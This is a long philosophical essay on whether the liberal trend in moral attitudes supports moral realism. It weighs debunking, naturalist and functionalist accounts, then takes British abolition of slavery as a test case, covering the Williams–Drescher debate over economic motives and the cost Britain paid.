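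Cofnas also argues that safety makes people gentler. Those who can rely on the police have less need to be aggressive, and those who seldom see violence are more shocked by it. People also empathise more easily with strangers they no longer fear. Cofnas admits that this is difficult to test directly. He has a stronger case against Huemer's figures for killing. The American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, and nobody thinks that Americans disapproved of murder less in 1990. A Yanomamö warrior in the Amazon told an anthropologist that his people were tired of fighting but could not trust their enemies to stop. A new moral insight would not have helped him, because he needed someone to enforce a peace.

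Cofnas's account also fits the limits of the trend. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57% said their government spent too much on foreign aid and 6% said it spent too little, although aid is less than 1% of the federal budget. We would expect this if people mainly want liberal treatment for themselves and those they live among. But concern for animals has also grown in many countries. Self-interest does not explain this, because animals cannot organise a revolt, so Cofnas must rely on empathy.

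### Does empathy track moral truth?

Cofnas calls both self-interest and empathy non-truth-tracking, meaning that we can explain the moral beliefs they produce without assuming that any moral truth exists. Arvan (2021) argues in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* that the self-interest part of this explanation has a gap. Cofnas explains empathy by natural selection, much as Street explains our basic values. The philosopher Colin Marshall holds instead that empathy detects moral truth, so that when we empathise with slaves, we perceive that slavery is wrong. Cofnas replies that the evolutionary explanation puts the burden of proof on the realist.

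But evolution also explains our eyesight, which helped our ancestors survive by giving them mostly accurate information about cliffs and predators. Empathy gives us accurate information too. Someone who winces at another person's burn has usually noticed real pain, and a slaveholder who felt nothing for the people he whipped may have failed to grasp how much they suffered. Nearly every moral theory treats suffering as relevant, so people who become more empathetic are in at least one way better able to make moral judgments.

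Whether that is enough depends on the kind of realism. A naturalist who thinks acts are wrong because of the misery they cause can say that empathy helps us detect wrongness itself. A non-naturalist needs the further claim that a stranger's misery gives us a reason to do something about it. Empathy makes this claim attractive but does not show it is true, and Street would say that natural selection explains why we find it attractive.

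Empathy is also selective. We feel it most for family and friends, and fear can suppress it. At Christmas 1914, British, French and German soldiers climbed out of their trenches and sang carols together. Informal truces continued in places for another year, until German gas attacks ended them. The soldiers' enemies were as capable of suffering after the attacks as before, so the soldiers' empathy changed without any change in the facts that would matter morally. A realist could say that fear distorted the soldiers' perception, but then she needs a way to tell clear perception from distorted perception without simply assuming that the liberal response is the clear one.

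Feeling empathy for individuals is also not the same as holding a view about slavery. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to awaken sympathy for Africans in America, but the novel follows a few fictional slaves. Readers who wept for Tom still had to infer that millions of real slaves deserved better, and this inference looks like consistency reasoning. Cofnas explains well why humans can empathise at all, but he is less convincing when he treats every conclusion people reached with the help of empathy as unconnected with truth. He relies there on the same evolutionary argument as Street, so he will not persuade a realist who already has an answer to her.

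### The need for a history of reasons

Hopster and Cofnas offer different causes for the same trend, and there are others. Hassan discusses Friedrich Nietzsche's theory that the weak invented the values of equality and compassion to protect themselves from the strong and take revenge on them. On this account, the values then spread because oppressed people in other hierarchical societies felt the same resentment. People may also want agreement for its own sake, as football teammates need to wear the same colour but don't much mind which. Or they may change their values for advantage. Hassan's example is medieval Scandinavia, where rulers could gain wealth and protection from powerful neighbours by adopting Christianity.

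To provide the history Hassan asks for, realists would have to show that moral argument caused people to change their views and that it persuaded them by its merits.

He is right about what the realist needs, but he goes too far in saying that the mere possibility of other explanations defeats the realist's argument. Huemer claims that realism is the best explanation of the trend, and a rival explanation challenges this only if it is about as plausible. Debunkers therefore need a historical account too. Hassan quotes the philosopher Shaun Nichols's remark that we have "too many good explanations" of where our norms come from and too little historical evidence to choose between them. If Nichols is right, we should be as reluctant to accept Nietzsche's or Cofnas's explanation as Huemer's.

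### Leffler's dilemma

Leffler (2023), in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, agrees with Huemer that moral progress has happened, and tries to show that this is a problem for non-naturalist realism. He extends Street's dilemma from evolution to other influences on our moral beliefs:

1. Contingent influences shape our moral attitudes to a significant extent.
2. Either these influences are related to the moral facts, as non-naturalists conceive of them, or they are not.
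3. If they are unrelated, they have almost certainly led us away from those facts.
4. If they are related, they tend to give us knowledge of those facts, but no good explanation of moral progress is likely to have this result.
5. So we do not know any non-naturalist moral facts.
6. If we do not know any such facts, non-naturalism is false.
7. So non-naturalism is false.

Leffler calls an influence contingent if it may affect our attitudes without reliably connecting them to moral facts that have no causal effects. His examples include social learning, prejudice and loyalty to a group. He uses moral progress to support the first premise. Like Huemer, he thinks attitudes have improved too quickly for evolution to be the main cause, so culture and psychology must have caused most of the improvement.

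Leffler does not think that a social cause by itself discredits a belief. Social influences shape our factual beliefs too, but we can check those beliefs. Someone who has learned from folklore that the howling at midnight is a ghost can go outside and find that it is the wind. Leffler thinks we have no comparable way to check beliefs about moral facts that cause nothing.

For the fourth premise, he compares Huemer's explanation with ordinary ones from social science, such as the hypothesis that countries that trade more come to think better of one another and so fight less. We can test that hypothesis by measuring trade, attitudes and wars. But we cannot measure when a reformer has intuited a moral truth, because grasping a truth and accepting a falsehood may look and feel the same. Huemer's explanation also assumes a special kind of fact and a special way of knowing it, and neither appears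 in any other explanation of social change.

This is a good objection to Huemer, who offered his realism to explain historical data. It is weaker against realists such as Chappell, who don't claim that moral facts help to explain history. A non-naturalist could also reject the sixth premise by saying that we know none of the moral facts, but Leffler thinks many would count this as a significant loss.

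Non-naturalists have another reply, which worked better against Street. David Enoch suggested that survival is good and that evolution favoured beliefs that help us survive. Our moral beliefs would then be roughly accurate even though moral facts caused nothing. Leffler answers that nothing similar is likely to connect culture with moral truth, because humanity has one evolutionary history but almost any moral view can become fashionable. A possible exception is Smyth's suggestion that security, education and contact with other people improve moral judgment. If it is correct, the social conditions that spread liberal values also made people better judges.

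Leffler's argument does not count against naturalist realists, because they think that moral facts can have effects. It also does not count against constructivists and some expressivists, because they connect moral truth more closely with our attitudes. Leffler doesn't intend to help error theorists or thoroughgoing relativists, who he thinks cannot explain moral progress at all.

### What realists can say in reply

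Huemer defines a debunking explanation as one that attributes moral beliefs to mechanisms "not suited to arriving at objective truths". Showing that a belief has a social cause therefore doesn't debunk it unless that cause is also unsuited to arriving at the truth. For example, many people stopped believing that women could not do mathematics when universities admitted women. Universities may have done so partly for the fees, but admitting women gave those people new evidence, and their new belief was true.

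Copying need not discredit a belief either, as the spread of handwashing shows. Kumar and May give the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city who chooses a busy café over an empty one because the crowd is evidence of good food. But the crowd is evidence only if some customers have tasted the food, and a realist still has to explain how the first reformers recognised a moral truth.

Realists can also say that a belief can be true even if we can explain why people came to hold it. Better lenses help explain why people came to believe that Jupiter has moons. Similarly, wealth may have helped people see that slavery was wrong because it left them with less to lose by admitting it. Kumar and May make a related point about meat. The availability of good plant-based food doesn't change the moral argument against factory farming, but it removes one of people's reasons for resisting that argument.

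But the comparison with Jupiter is open to Williams's objection, because the moons themselves help to explain what astronomers saw. Hopster claims that we can explain the liberal trend without mentioning moral truths, and that historians should leave out whatever an explanation doesn't need. Some realists answer that this begs the question, because someone who already believes in moral truths may think a complete explanation has to include them. Hopster replies that Huemer offered the trend as evidence for realism, so Huemer has to show that moral truths are needed to explain it.

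Hopster seems right about this. If ordinary causes made the trend fairly likely, realists lose one argument for their view, but they gain no new reason to think it false unless they had claimed that moral facts were among the causes. Cofnas likewise concludes that convergence by itself supports neither side. Hopster goes further and thinks that history favours antirealism, partly because antirealists can explain moral regress as easily as progress. But a theory that fits every possible history equally well gets no support from the one that happened. History could support only Hopster's claims about particular causes, and a realist can accept those too.

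### What evidence would help

*Testing Moral Progress* quotes Huemer's claim that it is difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved in an illiberal direction. Historians could check this against cases such as immigration and recreational drugs. The United States had far fewer laws against both in 1850 than it has now. A fair test would need a list of issues drawn up by someone who didn't know how opinion on them had moved.

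It would also need a rule for deciding which trends count. Huemer (2018), in *Debunking leftward progress*, notes that liberal democracies have moved strongly toward government regulation and redistribution of wealth in recent decades. He denies that this shows either to be objectively good. He may have good reasons to treat these trends differently, but he has to apply the same standard to the trends he welcomes. If self-interest or fashion can discredit support for redistribution, it might also discredit support for equality.

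Better evidence about individuals would help more than longer lists of reforms. Rehren and Blunden set out three conditions for showing that better information about other people led to better moral beliefs. The same individuals must have acquired both, the information must have come first, and no third factor can have caused both. For instance, people who carry a phone in their breast pocket might have more lung cancer because smokers' other pockets are full of cigarettes. Similarly, rising wealth might give people both better information about foreigners and more generous feelings toward them. Diaries, letters and repeated surveys of the same people could show whether they changed their minds after hearing an argument, after getting richer or after their neighbours did.

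Experiments can separate these causes more clearly. Kumar and May describe one in which researchers randomly assigned students to study an argument for vegetarianism or an argument for giving to charity. The students who studied the argument for vegetarianism bought slightly more meatless meals over the following weeks. Because the assignment was random, wealth and social pressure cannot explain the difference. But the experiment doesn't show that the argument was sound, and a skilful defence of eating meat might have had as large an effect in the other direction.

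A more revealing experiment would give people from very different cultures equally skilful arguments for equality and for hierarchy. If the arguments for equality were regularly more persuasive, even to people who would lose by it, Cofnas's appeal to self-interest would be hard to defend. Huemer's account would face the same problem if each side persuaded only those who stood to gain. Even clear evidence that the arguments for equality persuade more people would not establish realism, because Street could still attribute their appeal to inherited feelings.

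## Progress as better social functioning

Huemer thinks the wrongness of slavery never caused anything, which makes it hard to say why a history of abolition should mention that wrongness. Naturalist realists avoid this difficulty because they think moral facts can have effects. Some of these effects might push a society to change, which would give moral history a direction without any moral facts outside the natural world.

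### Railton's feedback mechanism

Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) contains the best-known theory of this kind. He defines an arrangement as morally right to the degree that it is socially rational, meaning that it approaches what people would rationally approve of if they were fully and vividly informed and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. People's interests can differ from their wants. For example, a girl who has learned to expect nothing may not want an education that would greatly improve her life.

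Railton thinks that societies can learn from neglecting people's interests, in roughly this way:

1. A society's arrangements discount the interests of some group.
2. This creates a potential for unrest, which may stay hidden because the group's members have learned to want little, live too far apart to organise, or fear punishment.
3. Circumstances change. The authorities weaken, for example, or people stop believing that change is impossible.
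4. The group and its allies press for fuller recognition of its interests.
5. The society's norms move closer to social rationality.

Beliefs about justice can come late in this process. Everyone in a society might consider it just while workers lose heart and officials find it harder to get people to obey. Railton thinks the neglected interests explain this discontent and later help explain why people come to believe their society is unjust. Williams thought ethics could not provide this kind of explanation, in which the facts help produce the beliefs about them. The rebels need not be aiming at a fairer society. Railton notes that groups that have suffered for a long time often rebel only when someone threatens their customary rights, and often want the old order back.

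His examples include rebellions against feudalism and campaigns for the vote, religious freedom and collective bargaining. But he expects only an "uneven secular trend" (a long-term one) toward including the interests of groups that can mobilise to some degree, and only if nothing else interferes. New World plantation slavery, one of the most brutal arrangements in history, began late and lasted for hundreds of years.

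Historians could check the theory's implication that norms should approach social rationality earliest where nearly everyone can harm nearly everyone else and has similar interests at stake, as with assault, theft and broken promises. Norms should approach it late where one side has much more power, as with slavery, caste and the position of women. This fits what Curry and his colleagues found, since nearly all societies praise respect for other people's possessions, but many have also allowed slavery. However, Railton already knew the broad outline of this history when he proposed the theory, and he calls his own account of it "sketchy, one-sided, simple-minded". He also admits that the history is too coarse to distinguish his definition of rightness from close rivals, such as one that replaces interests with pleasure.

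An antirealist could accept all five steps and still refuse to equate social rationality with moral rightness. She might say that neglected interests cause unrest, and that calling the neglect "wrong" adds nothing to the explanation. Railton can answer that impartial concern for everyone affected is what people usually mean by a moral point of view. He concedes that not everyone has a reason to adopt that point of view. A clever cheat can agree that cheating is unjust and still ask why he should care. Railton's theory therefore makes moral facts easier to believe in by dropping the claim that they give every rational person a reason to act.

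### Morality as long-term self-interest

Cofnas attributes the liberal trend largely to self-interest, which he says does not track moral truth. Arvan agrees that this undermines Huemer's argument for non-natural moral facts. But he points out that self-interest would track moral truth if moral truths were truths about self-interest. He defends a view he calls Enlightened Self-Interest Realism, on which people morally ought to do what best serves their own ends in the long run, including any ends that come from sympathy. This is realism in a weak sense. What is right depends on people's ends but not on their moral opinions, so a slaveholder can be mistaken about it.

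Philosophers in this tradition give different reasons why self-interest should favour liberal values. David Gauthier argued in 1986 that unrestricted markets expose everyone to harms such as pollution and concentrated power. Rational people would accept shared limits on their behaviour to prevent these harms, but they can expect others to agree freely only if the limits treat everyone fairly. Arvan starts from uncertainty about the future. People who steal, lie or kill often ruin their own lives, and nobody can be sure of being an exception, so a prudent person avoids the risk. Arvan thinks these theories have an advantage over non-naturalism because historians could check whether societies became liberal for the reasons each philosopher gives.

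Liberal norms clearly benefit the oppressed. Arvan argues that they also benefit oppressors in the long run, because oppressed people and their allies eventually make oppression harmful to the oppressors. His examples are the American Civil War and the #MeToo movement, which exposed sexual misconduct by powerful men. But he admits that some tyrants and slaveholders benefit from illiberal systems all their lives, and that this raises the question of whether moral requirements apply to them.

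This problem is more serious than Arvan suggests. Planters as a class eventually suffered losses in the Civil War, but those losses gave a Virginian planter who died rich in 1790 no selfish reason to free anyone. If slavery is wrong for the slaveholder only once it is likely to harm him, then the less power his slaves have to harm him, the less he wrongs them.

Arvan also discusses a 2019 theory by the philosopher Andres Luco that avoids this result by using an impartial standard. According to Luco, evolution gave us the capacity for moral judgment because it helped people cooperate. When we use this capacity, we judge what would impartially promote the well-being of people who interact with one another, however many there are. Luco therefore thinks that moral judgment tends to favour emancipation, and that moral facts, which he takes to be natural facts about well-being, can help cause progress.

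Arvan asks why we ought to promote well-being just because our moral judgment evolved to do so. He thinks Luco must either treat this "ought" as a non-natural fact, and so face Cofnas's argument, or say that promoting well-being serves our own ends, which is Arvan's view. But Railton's work suggests another answer. Railton compares morality to logic, which forbids contradictory beliefs even if a busy person has no reason to search her memory for trivial contradictions. Similarly, "you ought to free your slaves" can be true from an impartial standpoint even if it gives the slaveholder no reason to act. Luco could say this too, but he could then give the clever cheat no more reason to act morally than Railton can.

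### Kitcher's social technology

Philip Kitcher starts from problems instead of moral facts. The first problem was altruism failure, early humans' disregard for one another's interests. In the historical episodes we can study most closely, Kitcher finds no moments of ethical discovery like the breakthroughs of science. One of his examples of progress is the shift to punishing only the culprit. Under an old reading of "an eye for an eye", a father whose daughter had been raped could have the rapist's daughter raped in return.

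Like other technologies, ethics creates new problems as it solves old ones, so it acquires new functions, which may conflict with one another. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Kitcher's 2011 book *The Ethical Project*, he counts a change as progress if it serves the original function or one of these later ones better. He then defines truth in terms of progress and considers a moral belief true if it survives progressive transitions, according to the London Review of Books' review. While a realist would say that abolition was progress because slavery is wrong, Kitcher holds that it is true that slavery is wrong because people who go on making progress will go on believing it.

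In *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, Allen Buchanan (2012) objects that Kitcher treats two possible functions of morality as one. The purpose of moral rules might be to prevent the conflicts that altruism failures cause, or to prevent the failures themselves. Similarly, a landlord can stop complaints about a leaking roof by repairing it or by evicting anyone who complains. In the small groups of early humans that Kitcher describes, both purposes required the same rules, because each group needed every adult's cooperation and any adult could threaten to withhold it. Once some people became much more powerful than others, they could keep the peace by force without preventing altruism failures.

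Kitcher says that a repressive elite only treats the symptoms of altruism failure, so its rule does not count as part of the ethical project. But if the project's original purpose was to prevent conflict, it is unclear why treating the symptoms shouldn't count. If the purpose was to respect everyone's wishes for their own sake, Kitcher has started from a moral commitment, although he meant to explain how morality arose from something non-moral. This is a strong objection. Buchanan adds that early groups may not have been so equal, since they may have given women less say and depended more on their best hunters. Even a rule that respects everyone's wishes can give a wife's wishes far less weight than her husband's.

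Among Kitcher's other critics, Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, doubt that the kind of long-term progress he needs is likely. Rottschaefer (2012) accepts Kitcher's history and his view that it was progressive, but thinks a modest moral realism helps explain it.

### Safety and threat

Buchanan and Powell, as Cofnas summarises them, suggest that moral concern expands and contracts because humans evolved to adjust their concern for outsiders to their surroundings. Strangers could bring our ancestors disease, attack them, compete for food or threaten the group's cohesion with unfamiliar customs. They could also offer trade and mates. Ancestors who could tell when strangers were dangerous would have done better than those who were always hostile or always welcoming. If people still have this flexible disposition, they will tend to exclude outsiders from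 moral concern in harsh or threatening conditions and include them in safe and prosperous ones.

This would answer Huemer's objection that people could not have evolved to respond to a whole society's wealth. Even poor foragers met both dangerous and harmless strangers, so a disposition to respond to that difference could have evolved.

The hypothesis also predicts reversals. War, epidemics and shortages should narrow people's moral concern even if nobody has found a flaw in the arguments for equality, and that concern should widen again once the danger passes. Imaginary dangers should have the same effect, so a politician might turn voters against a minority just by persuading them that it spreads disease. Someone who believes in steady moral discovery has no similar reason to expect moral opinion to follow people's fears.

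Some evidence fits the hypothesis. According to the APA post, the security, education and connectedness that Smyth emphasises predict support for liberal values better than a country's region or main religious tradition. But the three often go together, so the comparison doesn't show that security made the difference. Surveying the same people before and after a sudden threat would be more informative.

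Cofnas objects that safety can't explain the improvement in how men treat women. He argues that men oppressed women because they had more power and did not need to take women's wishes into account, not because they saw women as a dangerous outgroup that might attack them or carry disease. Cofnas agrees that people who see each other as threats will not develop an inclusive morality, but thinks that oppressed people often have to fight for recognition even when nobody fears them. Buchanan and Powell could reply that safety only makes wider concern possible. If so, their hypothesis explains why concern shrinks in bad times better than it explains why concern grows in good times.

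### Sauer's case against moral facts

Sauer thinks progress doesn't require moral facts, just as wheels have improved enormously since prehistory without becoming truer. Some people who undergo a moral conversion feel that a truth outside them has forced itself on them. Sauer, following another philosopher, replies that the conversion may have another cause. For example, someone may oppose cruelty to animals because she saw *Bambi* at an impressionable age. People also have conversions for the worse, which moral facts would not explain.

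Sauer relies on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich to explain why liberal values spread. In Henrich's account, the medieval Church's policies on marriage and the family broke up close kin groups, and over time people became more analytical, more self-controlled, and more willing to cooperate with strangers. Institutions can then maintain such changes. Markets allow millions of strangers to benefit one another without caring about one another, and people in market societies tend to make fairer offers when experiments ask them to divide money with a stranger. Sauer thinks this explains why liberal values spread when they did, whereas Huemer's appeal to reasoning does not, because people have been able to reason for a very long time.

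Sauer also claims that there has been no moral convergence to explain, because people everywhere already shared the same basic values. He thinks this counts against realism. In physics, where there are facts to discover, a few experts disagree with nearly everyone else about the basic laws of nature. If there were moral facts, he argues, we should expect similar disagreement about basic morality.

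But shared values this general are compatible with slavery, so they do not explain why people later turned against it. Sauer still needs Henrich's history, or something like it, to explain that change.

### A stable society built on oppression

Imagine a kingdom in which a tenth of the population serves the rest. The servants have enough to eat, and they learn as children that the gods made them to serve. The king's soldiers quickly suppress the occasional rebel. Trade flourishes, and there has been no serious revolt in three hundred years.

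Railton can say that this kingdom is unjust, because people who knew all the facts and counted the servants' interests equally would not approve of it. It is probably also unjust by Luco's impartial standard. But Railton has no reason to expect the kingdom to change soon, since all the obstacles that keep unrest hidden are present. The kingdom may suffer in less obvious ways, such as by wasting talent, but he allows that an exclusionary society can be more productive in some ways because it gets more work out of people for less. A society can therefore be deeply unjust for centuries without the feedback from which its members would learn this.

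Arvan can say that the servants would be better off free. He has more trouble saying that their masters act wrongly, because the masters may never suffer for what they do. For Kitcher, the kingdom is a success if morality is meant to prevent conflict, but if morality is meant to respect everyone's wishes, the verdict depends on which wishes count. The servants may sincerely wish to serve, and Kitcher would have to consider what they would want if they had grown up free.

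Buchanan and Powell would expect such secure masters to become more inclusive, so the kingdom raises the same problem for them as the treatment of women does. Sauer might expect the kingdom to lose ground to societies that make better use of their people. Buchanan suggests fixing Kitcher's theory in a similar way, by adding that societies that suppress people's legitimate desires do worse in competition with others. This may well be true of industrial economies, which need educated workers. But if the servants only carried water, their masters might lose nothing by keeping them ignorant.

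### Animals

Cofnas could not explain the growth of concern for animals by self-interest. It is a problem for other theories too, because animals can't press their own claims. Sauer reports Buchanan and Powell's view that Railton and Kitcher must either deny that growing concern for infants, severely disabled people and animals is moral progress, or admit that their theories do not explain it.

Sauer answers by combining the two theories. Parents love a disabled child, as we would expect from Kitcher's account of altruism, and they can mobilise on the child's behalf, as Railton's theory requires. Railton says something similar about children and future generations, whose interests other people come to include in their own. The combined account works well for disabled children and fairly well for pet dogs, but badly for farmed fish, because hardly anyone loves a particular fish. Campaigners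 do mobilise for animals they have never met, but neither theory explains why they started to care.

It is also unclear whether the theories' standards include animals. Railton counts the interests of everyone affected, which seems to include pigs, but he also describes his moral point of view as a human one. On Arvan's view, we have moral reasons to treat pigs well only if doing so serves human ends, such as the wish not to see them suffer. Luco's standard concerns agents who interact, and it is unclear whether hens count as such agents.

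Buchanan and Powell's hypothesis does somewhat better. Animals pose little threat to people in modern cities, which makes it easier for those people to care about them, while a shepherd who loses lambs to wolves will probably have less sympathy for wolves. But many city people eat factory-farmed pork. They have nothing to fear from pigs, so something else must limit their concern, most likely the price of meat and the pleasure of eating it.

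### Who decides what morality is for?

We know what a wheel is for because people made it for a purpose. Nobody designed morality, so its "function" has to mean something else, perhaps the effect that explains why it evolved or has lasted. But what morality has done is not necessarily what it should do. Sauer quotes Jamieson's remark that a society could pass on more of its members' genes because rape is common there. No one would call this moral progress, even if moral rules first evolved because they helped people reproduce.

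Most functional theorists choose cooperation instead. But a slave plantation also requires much cooperation, so they have to say who should cooperate and on what terms, and their answers rely on moral ideas. Railton counts everyone's interests equally, Luco's standard is impartial, and Kitcher wants rules that acknowledge everyone's wishes. Sauer says the moral innovations that spread serve "legitimate human interests", and a slaveholder's interest in keeping his slaves is presumably not legitimate. Arvan uses no such standard, but he has the most difficulty condemning the slaveholder who dies rich.

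Choosing a moral standard is not a mistake if one does it openly. Railton says that his argument presupposes a particular moral theory. Doctors also need a standard of health before they can say that medicine has improved, and we don't deny the improvement for that reason. But nearly everyone wants to avoid pain and early death, whereas the masters in the imaginary kingdom reject the idea that their servants' interests count equally. The masters could say that morality exists to keep everyone in their place, and they could cite plenty of historical evidence, since many moral codes have done this for thousands of years. History alone cannot show that Kitcher is right about the function of morality and that the masters are wrong.

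Buchanan thinks people got beyond such codes by reasoning about them, and came to believe that human beings have rights whether or not they are useful or dangerous to anyone. In his view, the modern human rights movement was a direct response to the Nazis, who called disabled people "useless eaters". If he is right, an important part of moral progress was a change of mind about whose interests count, which has to come before any attempt to serve those interests better. But Rehren and Blunden found little evidence that moral reasoning causes moral progress, so people may have come to this belief simply because they were horrified by what the Nazis had done.

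## The abolition of slavery as a test case

The campaign against slavery shows more clearly than the reaction to the Nazis what moral argument can do, because it lasted about a century and left pamphlets, petitions, votes and accounts. Nearly every theorist of moral change uses abolition as an example, but their theories predict different things.

| Explanation of abolition | What we should find if it is right | What would count against it |
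|---|---|---|
| Moral discovery | Arguments came first and changed people's minds, even against their interests | Good arguments had no effect until something else changed |
| Economic cause | Profits from slavery fell before governments acted | Governments abolished slavery while it still paid well |
| Cultural contingency | The movement depended on particular events and could easily have failed | Unconnected societies abolished slavery in similar conditions |
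| Better functioning | Resistance by enslaved people made slavery costly, and reform followed | Reform came without pressure from enslaved people |

More than one of these explanations can be partly right. For example, good arguments might persuade people only once slavery has become less profitable.

### British abolition to 1838

In 1772 the judge Lord Mansfield freed James Somerset, whose owner wanted to send him from England to Jamaica for sale. According to the historian Orville Vernon Burton, much of the public wrongly concluded that slavery had ended in Britain. In practice, slavery there had nearly ended already. The historian Simon Newman argues in an article featured in Legal History Blog's *Newman on the End of Slavery in Britain* (2025) that most black people in Britain were free by then, many of them because they had escaped.

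Slavery continued in the colonies. Quakers set up the first British abolitionist organisation in 1783, and a broader committee against the slave trade followed in 1787. Early the next year, about two-thirds of the eligible men of Manchester signed a petition against the trade. Between 1791 and 1805, Parliament rejected several motions to abolish it. Parliament then banned the trade to recently captured colonies in 1806 and the whole British trade in 1807.

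This did not free anyone already enslaved. In Jamaica the slave population fell by 10.8% between 1807 and 1834, because planters had relied on new captives to replace those who died. In the Cape Colony, in southern Africa, households went on accumulating slaves for decades. *Capital and Coercion* (Martins, 2026) attributes this accumulation to slaves' value as financial assets rather than to a need for labour.

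In 1833 nearly 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation. One petition was almost half a mile long and carried 187,000 women's signatures. Parliament voted to end slavery in the West Indies, the Cape and Mauritius, and granted the slave owners £20 million in compensation and the slaves nothing. The law took effect on 1 August 1834 for more than 800,000 people, but most had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices". Britain ended apprenticeship in 1838.

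### Did slavery stop paying?

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because it had become an economic burden. On his account, the sugar colonies went into permanent decline after the American War of Independence. Their soil was exhausted, their planters were in debt, and they relied on a protected British market that could not absorb all the sugar they produced. "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition," he wrote, and he explained emancipation in 1833 the same way.

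Seymour Drescher answered Williams in 1977 with *Econocide*, a title he chose because he thought Britain had destroyed a thriving business. Drescher used the same kind of trade statistics as Williams and found the opposite pattern, as David Brion Davis, a historian of slavery, explained in The New York Review of Books in 1988. Trade between Britain and its West Indian colonies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The colonies' share of British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long decline only well after Parliament had abolished the slave trade.

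Other data support Drescher. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape report that British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production fell by nearly 25% in the British West Indies, while it more than tripled in competing slave economies.

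Williams still has defenders. In a 2012 exchange with Davis in The New York Review of Books, the economic historian Barbara Solow cited research by David Beck Ryden on the years just before 1807. Ryden found that London warehouses were full of sugar nobody would buy and that planters were begging Parliament for help. Davis replied that the decline Ryden describes lasted only from the late 1790s to 1807, that Ryden often ignores how the war with Napoleon disrupted exports, and that Britain was supplying a larger share of the Atlantic sugar market in 1806–07 than ever before.

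Even if Ryden is right about the glut, it would explain only part of what happened. A Parliament worried about too much sugar might stop its own colonies from buying more slaves. But it would have no economic reason to keep the ban after the glut had passed, or to spend decades trying to stop Brazil and Cuba from buying slaves when most Britons wanted cheap sugar. Historians also disagree about what the consensus is. Walvin, in *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026), says the general consensus this century favors an economic explanation, though he thinks it neglects changes in British culture. Davis says that the leading authorities on slavery have rejected the claim of economic decline, and the evidence about profits seems to support him.

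### What Britain gave up

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of about 0.3% of their income in foreign aid between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease. It also damaged relations with France and the United States, whose governments suspected that Britain wanted to control the seas.

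Most of the 1.8% is trade that Britain might have had, which is harder to estimate than money spent. The largest items are the lost slave trade (0.55%) and lost exports to the West Indies (0.54%). Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts account for only 0.05%, and the £20 million paid to slave owners for 0.09%. The published items add up to 1.95%, but the published total is 1.78%. The difference equals the figure for lost exports to West Africa, so the total may omit that item. Britain's loss would still be large if the true figure were half as high.

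A group of 769 cutlery makers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, although they expected to lose exports to Africa. There is similar evidence from Parliament. The Marginal Revolution blog post *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan on votes about whether to end the naval patrols off West Africa, which freed about 150,000 people. They found that members who voted to keep the patrols did so mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle.

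We should expect this if moral arguments can change people's minds against their own interests, but most of these people, like the northern voters who opposed slavery in America, had fairly little at stake. British consumers did pay about £5 million a year extra for sugar from 1835 to 1846, because import duties favoured sugar grown by free workers. But Parliament then voted to equalise the duties, and Britons were soon buying cheap sugar from slave plantations in Cuba and Brazil. Slaves also grew nearly all the cotton for Britain's mills until the American Civil War.

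The people with the most to lose from abolition seldom changed their minds. British planters were outvoted and then compensated. In the American South, where cotton made slavery more profitable than ever, white writers defended it with growing confidence, and it took a war to end it. The Quakers of Pennsylvania were an important exception. Some of them owned slaves, and reformers such as John Woolman spent years visiting these members to persuade them to free their slaves. In 1776 the Philadelphia Quakers decided to expel members who refused. Argument can therefore overcome a large personal interest, but here it did so in a small religious community that could shame or expel its members.

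### Why the 1780s?

If good arguments were enough to end slavery, it should have ended much earlier. Aristotle mentions people who thought slavery unjust because it rested on force. In the fourth century AD, the bishop Gregory of Nyssa asked what price anyone could put on a being made in the image of God. Neither Aristotle's opponents nor Gregory started a movement. According to Kaufmann and Pape, most Britons had long considered slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, but before the early 1780s hardly anyone wanted to act against it.

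The philosopher Nigel Pleasants argued in 2010 that people had lacked an alternative to slavery. As Hopster summarises his view, moral arguments against slavery succeeded only once wage labour let people imagine an economy without slaves. Before then, someone could think slavery evil as we think disease evil, a sad but necessary part of the world. Pleasants (2018), in *Would Aristotle Have Seen the Wrongness of Slavery*, quotes the historian Thomas Haskell's remark that before the eighteenth century "practically no one" regarded slavery "as an intolerable evil". The word "intolerable" matters because people can tolerate an evil that they think they cannot remove. Haskell must also mean practically no one among the free, because slaves who risked their lives to escape presumably found slavery intolerable.

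Pleasants's explanation fits the dates well, but wage labour was not as good for the planters as slavery. When slavery ended, many freed people refused to work under the harsh conditions that had made sugar so profitable, and planters in Jamaica, Trinidad and Guiana brought in indentured workers from Asia and Africa. Abolition seems to have depended on whether people in Britain could imagine doing without slavery, since wage labour could not compete with it in the sugar fields.

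Davis develops an idea from the historian David Eltis to suggest how British employers came to imagine this. Earlier in the eighteenth century, respected writers such as Bishop Berkeley had proposed enslaving British beggars to make them work. By the end of the century, employers had found that people would work voluntarily to buy goods such as sugar, tobacco and cotton clothes, many of them produced by slaves. Forcing people to work therefore began to seem unnecessary and even harmful.

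Haskell thought that markets also changed people's sense of responsibility. Most of us do not feel like killers when a stranger starves on another continent, even though we could perhaps sell our belongings, travel there and save her. We would feel guiltier if we could save her by some easy, familiar procedure. In 1985 Haskell argued that merchants who made contracts with distant partners and planned years ahead had learned to see themselves as able to affect distant events, and that slavery across the ocean then began to look like something they were allowing to happen. Sinha's *The Problem of Abolition in the Age of Capitalism* describes the long debate that followed with Davis, who had argued that the attack on slavery indirectly made wage labour and early capitalism seem legitimate.

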